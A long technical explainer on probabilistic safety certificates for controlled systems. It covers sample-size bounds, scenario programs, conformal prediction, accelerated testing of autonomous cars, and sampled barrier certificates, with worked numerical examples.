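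Bounding the escape rate requires something stronger than the one-step share. One candidate is the transfer operator, which maps the distribution of states at one step to the distribution at the next. *Escape Rates and Perron-Frobenius Operators* (Froyland and Stancevic, 2010) proves that if this operator has a large positive eigenvalue r, the state space can be split into two parts that both have escape rates below −log r. For r = 0.999, this is about 0.001 per step. Unlike the one-step share, the eigenvalue gives information about repeated steps.

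### One state or all states at once

A bound on the risk from the next disturbance avoids the problem of the road if it holds at every state. A car in the strip next to the kerb leaves with probability 1, so no such bound with ε below 1 can hold for the whole road. However, "at every state" can mean two things, depending on where the phrase stands in the formula. In their finite-time paper, Wu and colleagues distinguish a state-pointwise guarantee,

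for every x ∈ Z: P( P_d( f(x, d) ∉ Z ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

from a state-uniform one:

P( for every x ∈ Z: P_d( f(x, d) ∉ Z ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is again over the draw of the samples. In the pointwise version, we fix a state before drawing the samples, and the bound is probably correct for that state. In the uniform version, the bound from a single draw is probably correct for all states at once.

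Suppose there are 100 states and 100 equally likely draws, and draw 1 gives a false bound only for state 1, draw 2 only for state 2, and so on. For any state chosen in advance, the bound is correct with 99% confidence. But every draw gives a false bound for one state, so the confidence that all 100 bounds are correct is zero. A trajectory that visits all the states is certain to reach the one with the false bound.

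With finitely many states, engineers can fix this by making δ smaller. If each of the 100 bounds has a δ of 0.01%, they all hold together with at least 99% confidence. A car has infinitely many states, so adding up the δs doesn't work. Wu and colleagues suggest covering the safe set with finitely many small regions and using Lipschitz continuity to extend the bounds within each region, but they leave this to future work.

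They obtain a uniform guarantee for barrier functions that are linear in their adjustable coefficients by requiring the barrier condition to hold at every state for each sampled disturbance. The theory of scenario programs then bounds the probability that a new disturbance breaks the condition anywhere in the safe set. This probability is at least as large as the probability at any particular state, so the bound holds wherever the system goes next and can be multiplied over several steps. Their pointwise guarantees, which cover more general barrier functions, don't directly extend beyond one step.

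Wu and colleagues note that several earlier papers take a bound for one fixed function and apply it to a function chosen using the data. This step is easy to miss in a proof, but it needs a separate justification for the same reason that a controller chosen from samples does.

The risk level can also vary from state to state. Another of their methods bounds the one-step risk at x by λ + h(x), where h is a stochastic barrier function and λ limits how much its average value can rise in one step. This bound may be low deep inside the safe set, but near the edge it can exceed 1, where it is uninformative. A single risk figure for such a system must therefore refer to a particular state or to the worst one.

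### Questions to ask about a published ε

A reader needs a lot of context to interpret a percentage, as one result from the convex-computation paper shows. Wu and colleagues computed a set for a system with 12 state variables, each between −15 and 15, and three control inputs. The set fills 79.3% of the safe set, ε is 0.01, and the guarantee covers 98.7% of the states in the set.

- What is random, and what is it a share of? Here it is the state, drawn uniformly from the safe set. The states that violate the condition make up at most 1% of the safe set, or about 1.3% of the certified set. The model has no disturbances.
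- Where will the system spend its time? Suppose that in operation all 12 variables stay between −5 and 5. That region is a third of the range in each direction, so its share of the volume is (1/3)¹², or about two millionths. The tolerated 1% is more than 5,000 times as large and could contain the whole region.
- How long does the claim last? It covers one step. Even if 98.7% of the states pass, the next state may be one of those that don't.
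- Does the bound hold at the state the system is in now? The guarantee doesn't identify the states that pass, so the engineer would have to check the current one separately.
- What counts as a violation? Here it means having no control input that is sure to keep the system in the certified set. A system that leaves this set may still be in the safe set. On the other hand, a state can pass the test even if the controller in use picks the wrong input.
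- Is ε a limit on failure or a margin of error? It is a limit on the share of violating states here. If it were the error of a computed failure probability, the reader would need that probability as well.
- How small is δ, and how many attempts does it cover? In this example δ is 10⁻²⁰, so an unlucky sample is hardly a concern, even after many attempts. But a smaller δ would not change the answer to any of the other questions.

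## How many samples do a given ε and confidence need?

The cheapest guarantee comes from testing a finished controller and seeing no failure. Let p be the true probability that a run fails, for runs drawn independently from the reference distribution. Then N runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p exceeds ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, so a controller that breaks the limit passes with probability at most δ if

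(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)). Since −ln(1 − ε) is always slightly larger than ε, the simpler condition

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

is enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple rule gives 1,382 tests and the exact one 1,375. The table shows the exact numbers of tests, all without failure.

| ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 132 | 197 |
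| 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 | 20,713 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 138,149 | 207,223 |

Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra tests. Reducing δ from one in twenty to one in a billion takes only seven times as many, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of δ. At ε = 0.01, each further tenfold reduction in δ adds about 230 tests, which is why researchers can use a δ of 10⁻²⁰. Reducing ε tenfold, by contrast, takes ten times as many tests.

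The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the system, as with the uncertain matrices. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) also gives a minimum sample size that doesn't depend on the system's complexity.

These sample sizes limit the chance of certifying a controller whose failure rate exceeds ε, but a controller with a failure rate below ε may still fail the test. With an ε of 1%, a controller that fails on 0.5% of runs has only a 0.1% chance of completing 1,375 runs without failure. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.05%, a twentieth of ε.

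### Tests with some failures

A test can still support a guarantee if a few runs fail. If the true failure rate is e, the probability of seeing at most v failures in N runs is the binomial tail

B(v, N, e) = Σ C(N, j) eʲ (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to v

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. Binomial tail inversion takes the observed v and finds the largest e for which this probability is still at least δ. That value becomes ε. Any higher failure rate would have produced so few failures with probability below δ.

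*Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check sets computed for systems such as a simple walking robot. With 2,000 samples and a δ of 10⁻⁹, the smallest possible ε is 0.0103, which requires that no sample violate the condition. One violation raises it to 0.0119.

We can also fix ε and ask how many tests a given number of failures requires. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence:

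| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a controller with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

A longer test with a few permitted failures is therefore fairer to good controllers.

Engineers have to choose the row before testing. Suppose they plan 299 tests, see one failure, and continue to 473 to use the second row. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential procedures such as the one by Younes and Simmons, which checks after every run whether to continue, use limits that account for this increase.

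### Estimating a probability within ±ε

A clean test is cheap because one failure is enough to expose a bad controller. Measuring a failure rate that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 takes many more runs. The observed share of failures in N runs has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / N )

For p near one half, this is about 0.5/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a sample size that works for every p:

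N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many runs, the observed share is within ε of the true one with confidence at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this takes 72,544 runs, compared with 1,375 for the clean test. For ε = 0.001 and the same δ, it takes 7.3 million runs, compared with 13,809 for the clean test.

The 1/ε² requirement comes from failure rates p in the middle of the range from 0 to 1. If p is about as small as ε, the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(ε/N), and on the order of 1/ε runs are again enough.

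The same square appears when a certificate depends on an average. The stochastic barrier functions of Wu and colleagues limit how much the function's average value can rise in one step, and their method estimates that average from sampled disturbances. Their sample size is

M ≥ (U²/τ²) (2R + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

Here τ is the permitted error in the average, U limits the size of the function's adjustable coefficients, and R limits the size of the terms they multiply. With U = R = 1, τ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the required number of sampled disturbances is about 527,000. In return, the barrier condition only has to hold on average, whereas Wu and colleagues' other method requires it to hold for every sampled disturbance. They point out that this stricter requirement gives rare disturbances as much influence as common ones and may leave no certificate.

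### Choosing the certificate from the same data

All the numbers for clean tests assume that engineers finished the controller or certificate before they drew the samples. If they try K candidates on the same samples, the probability that at least one bad candidate passes is at most K(1 − ε)ᴺ, so they need

N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A choice among a million candidates only doubles the cost at δ = 10⁻⁶, from 1,375 to 2,750 tests.

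A barrier function with adjustable coefficients has infinitely many candidates, so ln K is infinite. The VC dimension replaces it. This is the largest number of points for which a family of sets can pick out every subset. For example, intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given any two points, intervals can contain both, either one alone, or neither, but with three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

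For barrier functions, the points are disturbances. At a given state, each choice of coefficients defines a set of disturbances that violate the barrier condition, and these sets form the family. If its VC dimension is d, it can pick out at most about (eN/d)ᵈ different subsets of N sampled disturbances, where e is 2.718…, out of 2ᴺ possible ones. Two candidates that pick out the same subset look identical on the sample, so the infinite family behaves much like a finite one whose logarithm is roughly d ln N. The bound that Wu and colleagues use is

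M ≥ (5/ε) ( ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε) )

If the barrier function is linear in m coefficients, d is at most m. For d = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound requires about 90,500 samples.

For the same linear functions, Wu and colleagues can also use the theory of scenario programs, which gives

M ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/δ) + m )

With m = 20, this is about 6,800 samples, less than a thirteenth as many. The formula also gives exactly the 5,206 samples that Campi and colleagues used in their noise example, where ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and they had three numbers to choose (the two controller settings and the noise limit).

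The scenario bound is lower because it covers only the optimal solution. In a convex problem with m adjustable numbers, at most m of the sampled constraints normally determine the optimum. We could delete all the others and get the same solution. The other M − m samples therefore act like a clean test of a design that they did not influence. We don't know beforehand which m samples will determine the solution, so we have to allow for every possible group. The probability of an optimum with a risk above ε is then at most

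C(M, m) (1 − ε)ᴹ⁻ᵐ

Campi and Garatti's exact bound replaces this expression with B(m − 1, M, ε), the binomial tail from the previous table. Choosing m coefficients therefore requires as many samples as testing a finished design with m − 1 failures allowed. For an ε of 1% and 95% confidence, one coefficient requires 299 samples and two require 473. For the same ε and a δ of 10⁻⁶, 20 coefficients require about 4,870 samples.

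The VC bound needs more samples, but it applies to every candidate that satisfies all the sampled constraints, including one from a solver that stopped at a local optimum. It also covers functions that are not linear in their coefficients, such as neural networks, if their VC dimension is finite. However, Wu and colleagues derive only a state-pointwise guarantee from it, whereas their scenario guarantee is state-uniform.

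A third option is to split the data, fit the certificate to one part by any method, and test it on the rest.

| Way to certify 20 coefficients with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ | Samples |
|---|---|
| Clean held-out test | 1,375, plus those used for fitting |
| Scenario program, exact bound | about 4,870 |
| Scenario program, simple formula | 6,764 |
| VC dimension | 90,542 |

The number of samples needed for the held-out test doesn't depend on the number of coefficients in the certificate. But if the fresh samples contain more violations than the engineers allowed, the certificate fails the test at that ε. If the engineers then adjust the certificate, they need new samples to test it again.

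Dietrich and colleagues show why fresh samples are necessary. Their algorithm draws 2,000 states from a candidate set, checks which ones leave the set, shrinks it and repeats. In one experiment it stopped only when none of the 2,000 states left the set, which would correspond to an ε of 0.0103. But it may have stopped at that round because the sample happened to miss states that leave. So they tested the final set on another 2,000 states, and over ten trials the average ε was 0.0111. Since this is above 0.0103, at least one of the fresh tests must have found a violation.

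Wu and colleagues also mention two techniques that make scenario programs less demanding. With wait-and-judge, engineers solve the program first and then count the samples that determine the solution. If only 5 samples do so in a problem with 20 coefficients, they can claim a lower ε. The repetitive approach solves smaller programs and tests each solution on fresh samples until one passes.

### Choosing when to stop

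A stopping rule is also a choice made from data, as the two bounds of Wang and Jungers illustrate. Their simpler procedure stops at the first step in which no sampled run leaves the safe set. It goes wrong if the states that leave at that step make up at least a share ε of the safe set and the sample happened to miss them all. For a particular step, this has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. But the procedure could stop at any step, and there may be several such steps. Each state leaves for the first time only once, so the shares for different steps add up to at most 1, and at most 1/ε steps can have a share of ε or more. The total probability of error is therefore at most

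(1/ε)(1 − ε)ᴺ

This is the bound for K candidates with K = 1/ε. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it requires 9,899 starting states.

The refined procedure, which continues to the last exit of any sampled run, has an error probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ and needs 2,995 samples. The factor 1/ε disappears because an error can only occur if the sample misses one particular region. This region consists of the states that leave after step k, where k is the last step at which the states yet to leave still make up at least a share ε. The region doesn't depend on the sample, so the bound doesn't require a sum of probabilities over different regions.

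The saving matters less when δ is very small. At δ = 10⁻²⁰, the simpler procedure needs only 15% more starting states, and its runs can be much shorter. Wang and Jungers also mention that a general inequality would give a bound of 4e^(−Nε²/2) for the refined procedure. That bound would require 8.8 million starting states instead of 2,995, because it contains ε².

### Conformal prediction

Some published guarantees need far fewer samples because they average over the luck of the draw. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for adding a margin of error to the output of any model, gives guarantees of this kind. Engineers run the controller N times and give each of these calibration runs a score, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. They can then use the highest score as a limit for the next run. If all the runs are independent draws from the same distribution,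 the next one is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. It exceeds the limit with probability at most

1/(N + 1)

So 99 calibration runs are enough for a risk of 1%, whereas the clean test needed 299 for 95% confidence.

The conformal 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. If no two scores are equal, the true risk of exceeding a limit computed from 99 runs is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets, and above 3% for 5% of them. On average, 1% of runs would exceed the limit if engineers drew a new calibration set for each run, but engineers who calibrate once and use the limit for years keep the risk that their one set gave them. They need a guarantee that holds for their own set with a stated confidence, which statisticians call calibration-conditional.

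*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows how to derive conformal prediction results from scenario optimization and vice versa. Choosing the limit is a scenario program with a single variable, which finds the smallest number that is at least as large as every score. To get a lower limit, engineers discard the k highest scores before solving the program. The probability that the resulting limit has a risk above ε is at most B(k, N, ε). The second-highest score from 473 runs is therefore a limit with a risk of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. A test with one permitted failure needs the same number of runs for the same risk and confidence.

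In the other direction, conformal reasoning gives the average risk of a scenario program. If m constraints always determine the solution, the average risk is m/(M + 1). With 20 coefficients, 1,999 samples give an average risk of 1%, but about 4,870 are needed for a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the risk is at most 1%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a later paper with the same title, extends the connection to controller design with discarded samples. It describes the connection as mainly useful for interpretation, since the bounds are no stronger than those of classical scenario theory.

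Engineers can use such a limit for verification if the score measures how close a run comes to failure. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* estimates the score's Value-at-Risk, which is the level that the score exceeds with only a given small probability. If this level is on the safe side of the failure threshold, the system fails with at most that probability.

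### Failures too rare to test for

According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), current standards limit the failure probability of products such as autonomous cars and flight software to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ or lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets these three limits takes about 30,000, 3 million and 3 billion runs, respectively, with no failures.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software to the strictest level. If the allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, so a single copy would have to run for 1.14 million years before engineers could expect to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than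 ten.

They also considered extrapolating from the errors that programmers have already fixed as a possible shortcut. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed bugs. Extrapolating with a straight line fitted to the logarithms gave a prediction that the program would meet the aviation standard once 23 bugs were gone. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and by the same prediction, finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing.

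*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to autonomous cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

If any deaths occur, the test must be longer. The standard deviation of the number of failures is about the square root of that number, so estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. For fatalities, this means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, if a fleet that really is 20% better is to have an 80% chance of passing. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. More frequent events need far less driving, and 3.9 million miles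 without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

Ten years later, Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Even without a single death, that would fall just short of 275 million, the smallest of the fatality figures.

For serious injuries, though, this distance is already enough to give a useful bound. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With 3 observed crashes, binomial tail inversion gives an upper bound of 7.75 on the expected number at 95% confidence. The true rate is then at most about 13% of the human rate, if we treat the crashes as independent and the human benchmark as exact.

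The 13% applies to the roads and software used for those miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The software has also changed over the years, so the cars drove some of the miles on earlier versions.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Engineers take many precautions when building such a car, and the post proposes asking how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose engineers have good reason to believe, with 90% probability, that a controller never fails, and fear that otherwise its failure rate is above 1%. After 239 clean tests, the probability that its failure rate is above 1% falls below 1%. A clean test with 99% confidence takes 459 runs and, as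 the workshop example showed, doesn't give the probability that this particular controller is good. But the engineers need a basis for the 90%, and the conclusion from the 239 tests is only as reliable as that figure.

### Faster tests and what they assume

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by driving alone, and they call for methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. The simplest way to accelerate testing is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for their aviation standard if each test lasts a tenth of a second. A system that receives one input a month could be tested in 16 days, and one that receives an input a day in 1.3 years. But a flight controller receives at least ten inputs per second, so testing it would still take 1.14 million years. Slower systems also tend to do more computing for each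 input, and someone or something must check each answer.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* suggests two further ways to reduce the number of samples, namely better test design and partial knowledge of the system.

Knowing part of a system can reduce the data needed, as with the car that halves its offset at every step. If large gusts are independent and have a probability of 10⁻⁴ per step, the car leaves the lane on at most about 0.5% of trips of 1,000 steps. Certifying that figure with 95% confidence by testing whole trips takes 598 trips without a lane departure, or 598,000 steps. If engineers trust the equation, they can sample only the gusts. Observing 29,956 gusts with no large one shows with the same confidence that large gusts have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, and the 0.5% bound then follows from the equation. This takes a twentieth of the data, but the conclusion now depends on the equation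 being correct and the gusts being independent.

Importance sampling is a form of test design that makes rare disturbances common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Instead of the reference distribution P, engineers draw disturbances from another distribution Q under which failures are frequent. Each failure then counts with a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities:

p = average over draws from Q of [ 1 if the run fails, otherwise 0 ] × P(d)/Q(d)

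Suppose a car crashes only if its camera and radar both fail on the same trip, and each fails independently with probability 10⁻³. The probability of a crash is then one in a million per trip. Estimating it to within 20% by ordinary simulation takes 96 crashes, or about 96 million trips. If engineers raise both failure probabilities to one half in the simulator, a quarter of the trips end in a crash. Weighting each crash by (0.001/0.5)², or four millionths, corrects for the change, because a quarter of four millionths is one in a million. This method reaches the same accuracy with about 290 trips.

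Engineers must know P to compute the weights, but not to run the clean test. If heavy rain disables both sensors together, the true risk could be as high as one in a thousand, and the simulation would still give one in a million. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several separately written versions of a program side by side. The method gives very high reliability only if the versions fail independently, and engineers can't confirm this by experiment at such low failure rates.

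Q must also cover every way to fail. Suppose low sun alone causes a crash on one trip in 100,000, and nobody thought to make low sun more common in the simulator. The 290 trips will almost certainly include no such crash, and the true risk will be 11 times the estimate.

Splitting, another standard technique, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Engineers divide the path to failure into stages, such as drifting 20 centimetres from the centre, then 40. Whenever a simulated run reaches a new stage, they save its state and start many new runs from there. If there are nine stages and a run at each one has a 10% chance of reaching the next, the failure probability is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. In the ideal case, where this chance is the same from every saved state, about 70,000 partial runs estimate the failure probability to within 20%, compared with 96 billion complete runs. Splitting needs a simulator that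 can restart from a saved state, and it works only for failures that develop gradually, not for those that skip the earlier stages, such as a car's steering breaking without warning.

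## How is a certificate of this kind computed from samples?

Checking a candidate certificate at one state requires simulating only a single step. Finding a candidate that passes at almost every state is harder, and samples used in the search support a weaker guarantee than fresh samples would. The methods below account for this differently. Scenario programs limit the number of adjustable coefficients, fit-and-test algorithms check the finished set on fresh samples, and methods for neural certificates count the samples that influenced the result.

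### Scenario programs

The smallest scenario program has one unknown. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, take the barrier function as given and measure how fast it can fall. Their function h has the opposite sign from the barrier functions above, so it is zero or positive on safe states and negative on the failure set. They record transitions of the closed-loop system, each from a state x to its successor x⁺, and find the largest γ for which

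h(x⁺) ≥ γ |h(x)|

holds for all of them. If γ is positive, every sampled transition ended in a safe state.

For the car in a lane that ends 1.5 metres from the centre, we can use h(y) = 1.5 − |y|. A transition from offset 0 to 0.4 lowers h from 1.5 to 1.1, so γ can be at most 0.73. A transition from 1.2 to 0.9 raises h from 0.3 to 0.6, which allows any γ up to 2. With these two samples, γ is 0.73, the smaller of the two bounds. If a gust then takes the car from 1.3 to 1.6, h falls from 0.2 to −0.1 and γ drops to −0.5. Whenever γ is negative, the transition that made it negative is a counterexample to invariance.

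Since γ is the only unknown, one transition determines it and the others test it. If engineers draw 1,375 transitions independently and γ is positive, then with a δ of 10⁻⁶, at most 1% of transitions break the inequality. Akella and Ames used this method to verify the simulator of the Robotarium, a laboratory for small mobile robots, but found counterexamples when they applied it to the real robots.

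Wu and colleagues, in their work on convex computations, let the samples choose the barrier function as well. Inside the safe set, their h is a polynomial, a weighted sum of terms such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂², and the m weights are the unknowns. Outside the safe set, h is −1. Once engineers have observed a state and its successor, every term is just a number, so the barrier condition is linear in the weights, however complicated the physics. For a system without control inputs, the procedure has five steps:

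1. Draw N states at random from the safe set and observe the successor of each.
2. For each pair, require h(successor) ≥ γh(state) − λ. Here γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the slack λ ≥ 0 is the amount by which the condition may fail.
3. Require h to be slightly positive at one chosen state, so that the certified set is not empty, and solve a linear program for the weights that make λ as small as possible.
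4. If λ is above zero, stop without a certificate. If it is zero, use the remaining freedom to maximise the sum of h over an even grid of states, which tends to enlarge the set where h ≥ 0.
5. Return that set, with ε = (2/N)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1). The extra 1 accounts for λ.

The 12-variable system that we used to interpret a published ε is an example of this method. Wu and colleagues chose polynomials of degree 2, which have 91 weights in 12 variables. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻²⁰, the formula requires 27,611 states, and the computation took 12 seconds. Their two-variable oscillator needed the same number of states, because a polynomial of degree 12 in two variables also has 91 weights.

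Wu and colleagues therefore describe the number of samples needed as independent of the dimension, which is true for a given number of weights. But a polynomial of degree 12 in 12 variables has 2.7 million weights and would need about 541 million samples, so engineers can only use simple shapes in high dimensions.

When a system has control inputs, a state passes if at least one input keeps the system in the set. The condition therefore involves the largest value of h that any input can achieve, which makes the program nonlinear. Wu and colleagues replace this maximum with a weighted average over a grid of inputs. The average never exceeds the maximum, so a state that passes the new condition also passes the old one. They begin with equal weights, solve the program, shift most of the weight at each state to the input that did best there, and solve again. In an example with two variables,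 the certified set grew from 7.9% of the safe set to 69.3%.

These averaging weights come from a separate dataset, so they are fixed before the final samples are drawn. For the 12-variable system, the grid has eight inputs and each of the two datasets contains 27,611 states. This requires about 442,000 simulated steps in total, many more than the sample size in the formula.

The sampled sets compare well with those from methods that use the equations. For the oscillator, a standard sum-of-squares method certified 57.6% of the safe set and a dynamic programming method certified 44.2%, both with guarantees that cover every state in the certified set. The sampled set with ε = 0.01 filled 53.5%, but its guarantee doesn't cover every state. In another example, neither of the other methods found a solution, while the sampled set filled 37.8% of the safe set, compared with the 40.8% that stayed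 safe in simulation.

### Sampling only the starting states

If engineers know the equations, they can sample only the starting states and impose the conditions on the motion everywhere. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* does this with interval arithmetic. The method covers the state space with boxes and bounds each term of the polynomial on each box. For example, where y lies between 1 and 2, y² lies between 1 and 4. If the coefficient of y² is written as c⁺ − c⁻, where c⁺ and c⁻ are nonnegative, the term is at most 4c⁺ − c⁻. This bound is linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can handle it.

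The bounds can be looser than necessary because different terms may reach their extremes at different points. Smaller boxes help, but their number grows quickly. In the example with 101 state variables, halving every range once would produce about 2.5 × 10³⁰ boxes, so the whole region had to be treated as a single box.

With that one box, the exact version of the method found no certificate, but the sampled version did. The barrier function in this example was linear, and interval bounds are exact for a linear function on a box. The exact version's failure therefore shows that no linear function could cover the whole starting region and also meet the program's other conditions. So the sampled version's certificate must leave out some starting states, although it covered all 10,000 samples. The omitted states are probably near the corners of the region, which random points in 101 dimensions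 almost never reach.

The paper gives this certificate an ε of 0.3%, with a δ of 10⁻¹². That ε is too low because the calculation counts only one unknown, a threshold, even though the 102 coefficients were chosen using the same samples. With all 103 unknowns, the simple scenario formula gives 2.6%. Testing the finished certificate on 10,000 fresh starting states would have justified the 0.3% if the certificate had covered all of them. For the pendulum, whose certificate missed 180 of 10,000 samples, the stated ε of 2.1% also omits a term from the paper's formula. The full formula gives 3.1%.

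### Fitting a set and testing it

A fresh test makes this counting unnecessary, so engineers can choose the set by any method. Dietrich and colleagues use this freedom for systems that repeat a motion, such as walking robots. They look at the robot once per stride, when a foot hits the ground. They call a set invariant if a robot that starts a stride in it also starts the next stride in it.

The algorithm from the earlier held-out test example starts with a set that should be large enough to contain the true invariant set. In each round, it simulates one stride from 2,000 random states in the set. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the starting states whose successors stay inside, and uses this ellipsoid as the next candidate. Once few enough states leave, it computes ε from 2,000 fresh states. It draws these from the final set rather than the whole safe set, so a set does not get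 a lower ε just by being small.

The rounds resemble the passes of the classical recursion, but fitting an ellipsoid can bring deleted states back, because the ellipsoid includes everything between the remaining states. In one test system, the true invariant set consists of two discs that touch at a point. With a δ of 10⁻⁹, the algorithm took an average of 139 rounds to find an ellipse with an ε of 7.7%. With a more flexible shape made from two overlapping bumps, it took 18 rounds, and ε fell to 4.1%.

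Dietrich and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops with probability 1, but their proof doesn't give a useful limit on how long it takes. The proof relies on the chance that a round happens to include no state that leaves. If 1% of the states leave, this chance is about two in a billion. In practice, the algorithm can stop earlier because the threshold allows some states to leave. Dietrich and colleagues set the threshold to the smallest value at which the algorithm reliably stopped within 200 rounds.

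The main example is the compass-gait walker, a model of two rigid legs joined at the hip. It walks down a three-degree slope without a motor, and gravity replaces the energy it loses at each footfall. Three numbers describe its state when a foot lands. No formula gives the next state, so the algorithm has to simulate every stride.

With a threshold of 4%, the algorithm stopped after 64 rounds on average over ten trials. The fresh tests gave an average ε of 0.0457, again slightly above the threshold.

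Dietrich and colleagues compared one of these sets with a set computed by a worst-case method that some of them had developed earlier. That method encloses all trajectories near the regular gait in a tube and proves that the tube leads back into itself. The sampled set had ten times the volume, so it was on average a little more than twice as wide in each of the three directions. However, 1.58% of 13,000 test points left the sampled set after one stride, while none left the worst-case set.

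The observed 1.58% is much lower than the certified figure of over 4%, mostly because the test is small. At this rate, about 32 of 2,000 samples would leave the set. With a δ of 10⁻⁹, which Dietrich and colleagues state for their two smaller examples, binomial tail inversion gives an ε of about 3.9% for 32 violations. A larger final test would bring the bound closer to the true rate without changing the set.

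They also tested whether the walker was in the set after 1, 2 and up to 20 strides. The share outside fell as the number of strides grew, which they take as a sign that the one-stride guarantee is robust. But each test checked only the final state, so a walker that left the set on the third stride and was back by the twentieth counted as a success in the 20-stride test. Since the regular gait is stable, many walkers that leave may well return, so we can't tell from the result how many stayed in the set throughout. The test did reveal a problem for the two discs, where the ellipse became less accurate after two steps.

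### Letting the samples set the bound

The fresh test requires extra samples, and the usual scenario bound depends on the total number of coefficients, even if most of them hardly matter. Wait-and-judge avoids both problems by using a bound that depends only on how many samples determined the solution.

Salamati and Zamani (2022), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, use this method for barrier functions. If k of the N samples determine the solution, ε is 1 − t, where t solves

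(δ/(N + 1)) Σ C(j, k) tʲ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over j from k to N

In the earlier example with 20 coefficients, the exact scenario bound gives an ε of 1% with about 4,870 samples and a δ of 10⁻⁶. If only five samples determine the solution, wait-and-judge lowers ε to 0.60%. If the maximum of 20 do, ε rises to 1.15%, because the formula must hold for every possible count.

The same principle can give a bound for a certificate that is a neural network, which usually has too many coefficients for a bound based on their number to be useful. In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) train a network V on whole trajectories of T steps. V must be zero or negative on the starting states and positive on the failure set. At each step of a trajectory, V may rise by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the starting states and its lowest value on the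 failure set. After T steps, V is still below that lowest value, so the system has not failed.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is zero when all the conditions hold. The algorithm keeps a short list of trajectories and adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the one where it is highest. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory's loss is at least as high and reducing it requires a change in a conflicting direction. The other trajectories don't affect the result, so training on the list alone would produce the same network. Statisticians call such a list a compression set. A new trajectory that violates the certificate would change the list, and theory bounds the probability of such a change in terms of the list's length.

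If the loss doesn't reach zero, the algorithm removes the listed trajectories from the data and trains again on the rest. Every trajectory it removes counts towards the bound.

Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and a δ of 10⁻⁵. They compared their bounds with a direct test, which only counts how many trajectories enter the failure set. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

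| System | ε with a certificate | ε from the direct test | Observed failures | Time to compute the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, always safe | 5.2% | 1.8% | 0 | 2.2 hours |
| Eight variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0 | 0.3 seconds |
| Two variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 5 hours |

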